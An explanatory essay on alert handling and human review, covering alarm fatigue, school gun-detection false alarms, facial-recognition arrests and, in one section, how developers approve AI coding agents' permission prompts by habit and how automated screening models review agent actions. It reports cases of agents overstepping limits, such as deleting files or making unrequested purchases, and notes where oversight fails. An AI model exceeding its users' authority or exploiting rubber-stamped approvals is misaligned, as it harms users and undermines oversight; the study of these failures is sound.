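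Atkinson did not examine the alarm-rate targets. They may be better founded, but they too seem to rest mainly on experience rather than on experiments showing that operators begin to fail at a particular rate.

The capacity calculation gives them some support. At 90 seconds per alarm, one alarm every ten minutes takes 15% of an operator's time, which leaves plenty for running the plant. The industry average would take 30% to 60%. But the same target would make little sense for a guard who can dismiss most alerts by looking at a second camera for eight seconds. An owner would do better to measure how long checks take and base the limit on that.

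A plant could also meet its monthly target for the average alarm rate and still have more alarms than operators can handle in the worst ten minutes of an emergency. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) recounts that during the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, alarms came faster than operators could respond.

### Removing, grouping and hiding alarms

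*Rationalisation* means reviewing each alarm to decide whether to keep it. Reviewers first remove alarms that require no timely response, because these don't meet the ISA-18.2 definition of an alarm. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine's cybersecurity display that lists signs of a real intrusion alongside notices about printer software. The crew can't fix some of the faults at sea, and other alerts come from the way the system was installed and will never clear.

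Removing those alerts from the watchkeeper's list would do little harm, but removing alarms for rare events could be dangerous. An alarm that has not helped in five years looks like a nuisance in the records, even if it is the only warning of a failure that happens once every twenty years. Reviewers therefore need to consider what an alarm is for as well as how often it has helped.

Grouping combines alarms that have the same cause, such as those from several sensors on one pipe. This saves time but can remove evidence that operators use. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, observed six operators who controlled the power supply to railway lines in London. Their screens repeated a lot of information, and the operators often used the duplicates for confirmation. For instance, after a circuit breaker failed, they could compare two displays to see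 how far the failure extended. A combined alarm should therefore show how many sensors agree and whether any do not. At the depot, a message that merged three cameras' alerts into "Person at north fence" could hide a second person.

Suppression hides an alarm under set conditions while keeping it available. A control system might hide "level low" once "level very low" appears, or hide low-pressure alarms while a pump is deliberately switched off. IOGP, the oil and gas producers' association, warns that hiding "level low" can mislead operators who use fixed alarm tiles, because they may think the dark tile means the level has recovered. Rules based on the plant's state also hide the wrong alarms if the software misidentifies that state.

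Before a fatal blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma in 2018, the day and night drillers had both switched off the entire alarm system. If left on, it would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, partly because it was poorly designed for the different phases of drilling. Suppressing alarms that did not apply to the current phase might have given the drillers less reason to switch everything off. But the crew had set up the equipment in an unusual way that made the well's data hard to interpret, and a suppression rule written for the normal set-up could have hidden an important alarm.

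The case is weaker evidence of alarm neglect than it first appears. US investigators concluded that most of the alarms would not have warned of the gas entering the well, so leaving the system on might have changed nothing. The Halden control-room experiment also showed that fewer alarms don't guarantee better performance.

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the limit on alerts to the operator's workload. Their software would estimate how busy a submarine's crew is from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and hold back low-value alerts at busy times. A real intrusion would also do the most damage at these times, so the software would separately lower the threshold for escalating alerts when the submarine's communication links were exposed. It would also keep every alert it held back for later audit and regularly require a person to review a sample. The design has no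 results yet, and it is still a hypothesis that such data can predict how well people review alerts.

### What a high override rate means

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in the attention people give to alerts after receiving many of them, especially false ones. Hospitals and security teams are the usual examples. Override rates for older medication alerts were as high as 96%, as noted in the section on thresholds. For bedside alarms, Conklin and colleagues cite reviews reporting up to 350 alarms per intensive-care bed per day, about one every four minutes, and invalid-alarm rates of 85% to 99.4%.

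In a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day and being unable to deal with 67% of them. The 83% false-alert rate quoted earlier comes from the same survey. Vectra AI sells attack-detection software and has a commercial interest in showing that security teams are overwhelmed. The figures also rely on the teams' own reports, not on an independent review of the alerts.

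If these figures are accurate, the teams are seriously short of time. Checking 4,484 alerts a day at 90 seconds each would take 112 hours, or 14 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. How much harm the shortage does depends on which alerts go unhandled, and the figures don't include that. About 3,720 of the alerts would be false, and the teams would leave about 3,000 unhandled. Every unhandled alert could be false if analysts were excellent at recognising false alerts from their titles, but if they chose at random, they would leave about 510 real problems unhandled each day.

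A hospital's override rate is similarly ambiguous. When only 5% of drug alerts are worth acting on, a doctor who overrides 95% may be judging every alert correctly, or may be dismissing them all unread and occasionally changing an order by chance. Researchers can tell which only by checking whether each override was right.

Fatigue should also make operators respond less over time to alerts that are no less accurate than before. The Philadelphia warfarin pop-up lost some of its effect after three months, which fits this pattern, although clinicians may also have learned which patients were exceptions. If most overrides are sound, the remedy is to remove bad alerts, because telling doctors to pay more attention would only make them spend longer on messages they are right to close.

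### When an AI agent asks permission

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions. A coding agent, for example, may read files, edit them and run commands on a developer's computer. Many agents ask the user to approve or reject certain actions before taking them.

These prompts reverse the usual effect of fatigue. A tired guard can ignore an alarm and do nothing, but a tired developer who ignores a permission request leaves the agent stopped, so the easiest response is to approve. The user is supposed to treat the request as a proposal and weigh it against the task and the likely consequences. Once approval becomes a habit, the request triggers the action almost as surely as if the agent had never asked, but the record still shows that a person agreed.

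Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions.

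The 97% approval rate is poor evidence on its own that many people click by reflex, although Anthropic reads it that way. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its Codex agent rejects most dangerous requests in tests, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it sees in real use because nearly all of them are harmless. A perfectly attentive person might also approve that many.

A better test is whether people reject a request they should reject. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

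The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.89 on the measure of trigger use from the section on alert channels, where 1 would mean that danger made no difference. The ratio rises to about 0.98 after 50 prompts. This comparison is rough because the groups differ, and the testers were probably less careful because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would have to be several times higher before the prompts gave much protection.

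Developers describe themselves as more careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

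Being careful about an agent's code doesn't seem to make people careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and face more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

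Code review may also become less thorough with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also left fewer comments, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and better code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments.

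Some approval prompts give even a careful reader little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a set-up script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

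### Fewer prompts, grading by risk and automated screening

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to set boundaries in advance. A *sandbox* is a restricted area where an agent can work freely but cannot reach other files or unapproved websites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Nobody reviews actions inside the sandbox as they happen, so it should contain only what the user can restore or is willing to lose.

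Users who get too many approval requests make their own rules about what to allow, often poor ones. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its staff who used Codex let it run any command beginning with "python" without approval, which allows it to do almost anything a program can do.

Grading actions by risk reserves approval prompts for those that matter most. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, because users can undo the edits. It checks most other actions. Grading matches what people say they already do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. However, grading works only if the grade reflects an action's real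 effect, and a harmless-looking command can have serious consequences.

In automated screening, a second model reviews each risky action in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this reduces interruptions, using 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 720 went outside the sandbox and would each have interrupted someone. At 15 seconds a prompt, reading them would have taken three hours. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agents found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so only three reached a person.

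Screening also outperformed the testers in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that they mostly approved. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

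Screening could also make the remaining prompts more informative. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, all of them outside the sandbox. If a user gets 720 prompts, one in 72 is for a dangerous action. Anthropic's screening wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so it would flag about 40 of them, along with eight of the dangerous ones. If it passed these 48 to the user instead, about one in six would be dangerous. The alarm research suggests that people would take such prompts more seriously.

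*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason for doubt. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or rejected every action, and another saw only those that a model had flagged. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

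| | Approve every action | Automated screening | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The screening model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so they made up 70% of the prompts its group saw. Seeing fewer prompts saved this group time overall, even though people spent about 12 seconds on each one, compared with 8 seconds in the group that saw everything. However, they did not block more of the unrequested actions.

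The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts in it, so the prompts went to a more permissive group, but this can't explain the whole difference. Yan also assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. A user who had not asked for $12 travel insurance might still have been glad to have it, whereas hardly anyone wants an agent to delete a production database.

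*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. One promising change is to ask users about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of plans. They probably reject many of those plans mainly because they want a different approach rather than because of safety concerns, but the rejections show that the same users exercise judgement when a prompt describes something they understand and care about. A plan would need to name any step that the user cannot undo. Otherwise, an agent could treat approval of "clean up old branches" as permission to delete copies of the code that colleagues are still using.

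## Deciding who receives an alert, who may cancel it and who acts

In the examples so far, one person received each alert and decided what to do, but many organisations send the same alert to several people at once. Suppose the depot's message goes to Ana and to her manager. Ana looks at the second camera, recognises the track crew and closes the alert. Ten minutes later, the manager opens the original message on a phone and asks the police to send a car, even though Ana has already closed the alert.

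*Routing* an alert means deciding who receives it, who may cancel it and who may act on it. A Maryland school district had decided much of this in writing before armed police detained four students over a bag of crisps.

### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Omnilert is software that searches footage from existing security cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools introduced it in 2023 and had equipped all its schools by spring 2024. When the software flags an object, trained staff in the district's safety office review the alert. They either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

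On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice and had just finished a bag of Doritos. The timeline below combines the district's account with details from The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* and its later reporting.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7:04 pm | The software flags an image of Allen. Omnilert's own monitoring team looks at it and forwards it within seconds |
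| 7:04 | The alert goes to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department school-safety official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

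Allen said officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisp bag. According to the district's timeline, staff cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* gives the impression that staff cancelled it after the search.

Omnilert and the district both said at first that the technology had worked as intended. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that, according to the superintendent, a person had to verify a threat before police responded. People had checked this alert and found no threat, but the principal could still contact a police officer directly, and nothing in Omnilert could stop the response that followed.

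### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text message. Investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a student's hand on a phone screen could overlook that message. The principal told investigators she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police before noticing the cancellation. By then, the police had cleared the grounds.

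The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on. It could not produce attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports a stronger claim from the students' lawsuit, that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The claims differ because an alert can correctly identify a gun that needs no police response, such as a police officer's holstered pistol. The first figure therefore doesn't give the share of alerts that identified real guns, but it does show that a principal had little reason to call the police based on an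 alert alone.

The investigators found no racial bias in the software, which they said had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and its police partners.

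### What the students allege

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its police department and the school system on 17 November 2026, according to Kelleher in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*. They want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until its training and procedures improve. No court has ruled on their claims.

International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* gives the most detailed account of the complaint. The students allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert. More than ten minutes later, they say, the principal opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it. Dispatchers then sent officers at 7:21.

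If the alert showed a 90% rating, the rating can't have meant a 90% chance that the school needed the police, unless highly rated alerts were far more reliable than the rest. The principal may not have known that.

One of the students' lawyers says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general says she hadn't noticed it. A clearer cancellation message would help a principal who missed it, but one who read it and disagreed would need a rule about whom to call. According to the suit, the responding officers also had the picture and didn't review it before drawing their guns. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" and that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation.

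The district continues to defend the system, as TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports.

### How a cancelled alert reached armed police

The district meant the principal's alert as background information, but it was a message about a possible gun at her own school, with a video attached. Few people would read that and do nothing. The district itself was unclear about what she should have done. Its spokesperson first said she had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, but later said administrators should deal directly with the central safety office.

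A principal may need to know that something happened, but could learn it from a message sent after the review: "7:06 pm. Safety staff checked a possible weapon near the benches. It was a crisp bag. No action is needed."

The cancellation was also easy to miss because it didn't replace the alert. A second text message leaves the first one on the phone, with its more alarming picture. An app could overwrite the alert, so anyone opening it would see "Cancelled" across the image and the reason underneath. That wouldn't stop someone from forwarding an old screenshot, as the students allege happened here, so every image should carry a time and a reference number. Police dispatchers should be able to use these to look up the alert's current status before they send anyone.

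The doubt about the object was lost as the alert passed from person to person. Omnilert's reviewers forwarded an image that, in their view, closely resembled a gun. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica story, reports that the principal messaged the school's police officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. By the time officers arrived, they were responding to a person with a weapon. A caller in a hurry will tend to use a familiar category of police call, such as "person with a weapon", and "computer-flagged picture, which may not show a weapon" probably isn't one.

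People further along the chain could also reasonably assume that someone else had checked. Omnilert's spokesperson said the company's team had "verified" the image, meaning that it looked like a gun. In the district's procedure, staff "validate" an alert when they want the police to respond. Anyone who confused the two terms could think that the decision to call the police had already been made. The precinct got the report from a police officer, who had got it from a principal, and both would seem to be good sources.

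The principal doesn't seem to have treated the alert purely as a trigger. She enlarged the picture, tried to reach safety staff and, by one account, passed on her doubts. Asking a police officer to look into it may have felt like another check. But the officers who came had been told about an armed person and responded to that. A group can respond to an alert as if everyone had obeyed it, even when each person treated it as advice.

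### How many people should be able to call for a response

Extra reviewers make a needless response less likely only if all of them have to agree before anyone acts. If any one of them can start a response, each extra reviewer makes a needless one more likely. The district's written procedure gave the decision to the safety office, but in practice any recipient who knew a police officer's number could start a response.

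Suppose each of *n* recipients has a small chance *q* of passing on a false alert to the police, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose also that each recipient has a 20% chance of failing to see an alert in time, and that *q* is 0.1%.

| People who receive the alert and can call the police | True alerts nobody sees, per 1,000 | False alerts passed to police, per 1,000 |
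|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | Almost none | 15 |

Sending an alert to three people instead of one prevents most of the missed alerts. Sending it to fifteen instead of three prevents only about eight more misses per 1,000 true alerts, and adds twelve needless calls per 1,000 false ones. Nearly all alerts in Baltimore County turned out not to need the police, so the extra calls would far outnumber the extra true alerts seen.

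Real recipients don't respond independently. People who see fourteen other names on an alert may assume that someone else is dealing with it, so a long list may not even prevent missed alerts as well as the table suggests. Alerting two or three people with a clear order of responsibility is probably safer than alerting fifteen people without one.

Any restriction on who can call the police should apply only to calls based on the alert alone. A principal who has seen only the alert should call the safety office, but one who has seen a gun, heard shots or received a threat should call the police without waiting for the safety office, because the principal then has information that the office lacks.

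### A clarinet in Florida

The reviewers at Kenwood assessed the alert correctly, but in December 2025 reviewers working for another company, ZeroEyes, confirmed a false one. The company's software had flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, who was wearing camouflage for a dress-up day and holding a clarinet like a rifle. The school went into lockdown and police searched the building. ZeroEyes defended the reviewers' decision, saying it was better to send police than not.

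Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes software that sends images of possible guns to a remote operations centre. Staff there validate the images, and alerts then go automatically to the local police. The process reportedly takes less than five seconds. ZeroEyes says its reviewers never see a live feed and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun.

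This protects students' privacy, but the reviewers see little except the image that the model misclassified. Like the model, they can therefore mistake a clarinet held like a rifle for a gun. Someone at the school might have known about the dress-up day or recognised the student from the band. VOLT AI, a competitor, lets its reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, according to Education Week (2025). Omnilert's customers can choose to have school officials, instead of the company's reviewers, monitor the alerts.

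School staff know the school better, but a remote team can watch around the clock and sees far more alerts. A remote reviewer who was unsure could phone the school before calling the police. The call takes time, and the gunman at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 fired ten shots in 17 seconds. No review would be fast enough once shooting had started, so review is mainly useful when a camera detects a gun before then.

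At Antioch, Omnilert produced no alert because the gun was not visible to its cameras. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor is suing the company, which also faces a lawsuit over an alert about a bag of crisps. Omnilert calls missing a real gun the worst possible outcome and says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review. That seems a sensible policy for the software, but it leaves the people who receive the alerts to filter out the false ones.

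These cases made the news because of what happened, so they don't show how often gun detection goes wrong. Nobody has published a full count of alerts, wrong responses and missed guns. Undark reported that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use Omnilert, and it found little or no evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real schools. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, including fake ones.

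Companies keep their false-alert rates private, according to Fortune (2025), so outsiders usually learn them only if a school keeps its own records. One district's records for Gaggle, a different kind of tool that monitors students' online activity, showed more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. We can't infer from that rate how often cameras mistake objects for guns.

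### Facial-recognition leads that became arrests

Police forces have tried to control how officers use facial recognition results through the label they give them. The software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. Police policies commonly call a match an *investigative lead*, which officers may follow up but which does not justify an arrest on its own.

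In 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran an image from the security video through facial-recognition software, which matched it to Robert Williams's driving-licence photograph. They wrote in their report, in capital letters, that the match was only a lead and not probable cause for an arrest. A detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, who was not the thief. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

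The detective had technically followed the label by getting more evidence before making an arrest, but that evidence largely repeated the software's comparison. The software had found Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then picked the photograph that most resembled the same man.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a matched person is the thief, and a witness picks the thief from a line-up 70% of the time. If a witness would pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt from 30% to 75%. If the innocent person is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, it rises only to 37.5%:

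$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.7}{0.1}=3 \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.7}{0.5}=0.6$$

These are odds, so 3 means a 75% probability and 0.6 means 37.5%. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match has the same weakness if both compare the same two photographs.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to stricter rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial-recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They also need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. This requirement is much more useful than the label "investigative lead" because it specifies what officers must find before they can make an arrest.

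The problem extended beyond Detroit. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after facial-recognition matches without other evidence connecting them to the crime. The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationally. These figures don't give an error rate because, as with the school alerts, they cover only the cases that came to light, and the total number of searches is unknown.

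### Patriot and Aegis

Military air defence shows that organisations can use similar automation in very different ways. The US Army's land-based Patriot missile system and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis combat system both track aircraft and missiles, help identify them and can fire automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares the two and argues that doctrine and training help determine how far operators defer to the machine.

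During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radar sites. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

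That training made some sense for a heavy missile attack, where delay could be fatal and many tracks would be real threats. But a review by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile in the 2003 campaign. Crews kept the same habits even though a much smaller share of tracks were threats.

In the second shootdown, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), an officer responding to a false missile track ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer had not ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched once they were ready.

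On an Aegis ship, the captain decides in advance which kinds of target the system may engage and how much it may do on its own. Crews plan and test these settings for each mission, and someone must turn a physical key before the ship can fire. The fully automatic setting is for attacks too fast for people to handle. Operators therefore know whether to judge a target themselves or let the system respond, and they practise both.

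Human control did not always make Aegis safe. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effects of doctrine and training, because ships and land batteries face different threats, and a ship's captain can often stand in the same room as the operators, while a Patriot crew may depend on a radio link. But it suggests that buying a system with a "human review" step does little to determine how operators will use it, since the Army and the Navy both had people at the controls but taught them different things about their role.

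### A model routing chart

The chart below applies these lessons to a school district with a gun-detection system. The time limits are illustrative, and a district would need to test them in drills.

| Recipient | Authority | Time limit | Cancellation | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, in the safety office | Confirms or cancels the alert, and phones the school if local knowledge could help | 30 seconds to accept the alert, then 60 to decide | Overwrites the alert on every device and gives the reason | The alert moves to the second reviewer |
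| Second reviewer, at another desk or site | Takes over the decision and tells the first reviewer | 30 seconds to accept, then 60 to decide | Same as above | The school contact and the police dispatcher get the alert, marked "not reviewed" |
| School contact on duty | Answers the reviewer's questions and starts a lockdown if the alert is confirmed. Calls the police directly only with new evidence, such as seeing a gun | 30 seconds to answer a call | Cannot cancel, but can give the reviewer a reason to | The reviewer decides without local information |
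| Police dispatcher | Sends officers and passes on the image, its status and any doubts | Immediately after a confirmed or unreviewed alert | Recalls the officers, who must each acknowledge the recall | The reviewer calls the emergency number |
| Responding officers | Look at the image, check its status and decide how to approach | Before confronting anyone, unless there is an immediate threat | Stop the response when the dispatcher recalls them | If they can't reach the dispatcher, they treat the report as unconfirmed |
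| Other administrators | None during the incident | None | They see only the final outcome | Nothing happens |

The hardest choice is what to do when neither reviewer answers. At the depot, an unanswered alert could wait if the owner would rather risk a theft than send a needless patrol. A school has more to lose. If 1% of alerts need the police and no check is possible, calling the police is worthwhile when a missed emergency would do more than 99 times as much harm as a needless call. Many parents would say that a missed gun in a school is that much worse, so in the chart, unreviewed alerts go to the police.

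The harm from a needless call also depends on what the caller says. Officers who have a picture marked "not reviewed" can look at it on the way and may approach more cautiously than officers who have only heard about a person with a weapon. But if unreviewed alerts become common, the default is no longer a backup, and the district should add reviewers or switch the system off during hours when nobody is there to answer.

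## Testing whether people use alerts as advice or as triggers

Suppose the depot's records show that guards sent a car after 95% of last month's 1,000 alerts. If 950 of the alerts were true, a guard who judged every alert correctly would have sent 950 cars. A guard who picked 95% of the alerts at random would have had the same acceptance rate, but would have sent about 48 cars to false alerts and missed about 48 intruders.

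The owner can tell whether people use alerts as advice or as triggers only by comparing how they respond to true and false alerts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure people's use of AI advice, adopts a definition based on the same comparison. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, so someone who does well by accepting everything from an accurate system is merely complying. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a system from how well they tell its signals apart, because a problem with either can lower performance on its own.

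### Two teams and the system alone

In an invented test, two teams of guards each respond to 100 true and 100 false alerts. The last column shows what would happen if the system sent the cars itself.

| | Team A | Team B | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars sent to true alerts | 95 | 92 | 100 |
| Cars sent to false alerts | 80 | 15 | 100 |
| Right responses out of 200 | 115 | 177 | 100 |
| False-alert rate divided by true-alert rate | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 |
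| d′ | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

The measure d′ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of true alerts a team acts on and *F* the share of false ones, then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For team A, d′ is 1.645 − 0.842, or about 0.8. For team B, it is 1.405 − (−1.036), or about 2.4.

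Each alert leaves a guard with a stronger or weaker impression that someone is there, and the guard sends a car if the impression is strong enough. True alerts give stronger impressions on average than false ones, though the two overlap. The measure d′ is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the impressions. In this test, a guard who needed equally good evidence to act or to dismiss would be right about 66% of the time with a d′ of 0.8 and about 89% of the time with a d′ of 2.4.

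A guard who obeys every alert and a guard who ignores every alert both have a d′ of zero. A second measure, *response bias*, separates them:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

A negative value means that a team leans towards acting. Team A's is −1.24 and team B's is −0.18. Trigger use therefore appears as a low d′ with a strongly negative bias, and neglect as a low d′ with a positive one. (If a team acts on all 100 alerts of one kind, *z* is infinite, so analysts usually add half a response to each count.)

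Even if guards can tell alerts apart, their judgment may not be useful. The table below gives the average cost per alert, using the earlier model's costs of 100 for a missed intruder and 20 for a needless patrol. It leaves out the time guards spend checking.

| Share of alerts that are true | Team A | Team B | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, as at the quiet depot | 14.3 | 3.8 | 16.9 |
| 67%, as at the busy depot | 8.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
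| 95% | 5.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

At the quiet depot, team B saves the owner most of the cost of false alerts. When 95% of alerts are true, team B costs the most, because it dismisses 8% of real intruders to avoid a few wasted journeys. The owner would do better to let the system send the cars. The two teams would then accept 94% and 88% of alerts, a small difference given how differently they treat the false ones. The calculation assumes that the teams keep the same habits whatever share of alerts is true. The experiments on thresholds make that unlikely, so a test should use the share that guards will meet on the job.

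Real decision-makers often do worse than the system alone for a different reason. They tend to keep their own answers when the AI disagrees. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which is lower than team A's, and a positive bias of about 0.6, which means a leaning toward keeping one's own answer.

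The AI disagreed with the person in 34 of every 100 cases, and it was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People ended up right in about 18 of the 34, and would have been right in 21 if they had always switched to the AI's answer. Explaining the AI's answer did not clearly improve d′ overall. These values do not apply to the depot, because these people had made a judgement before they saw the advice, while a guard there looks at a camera only because of an alert.

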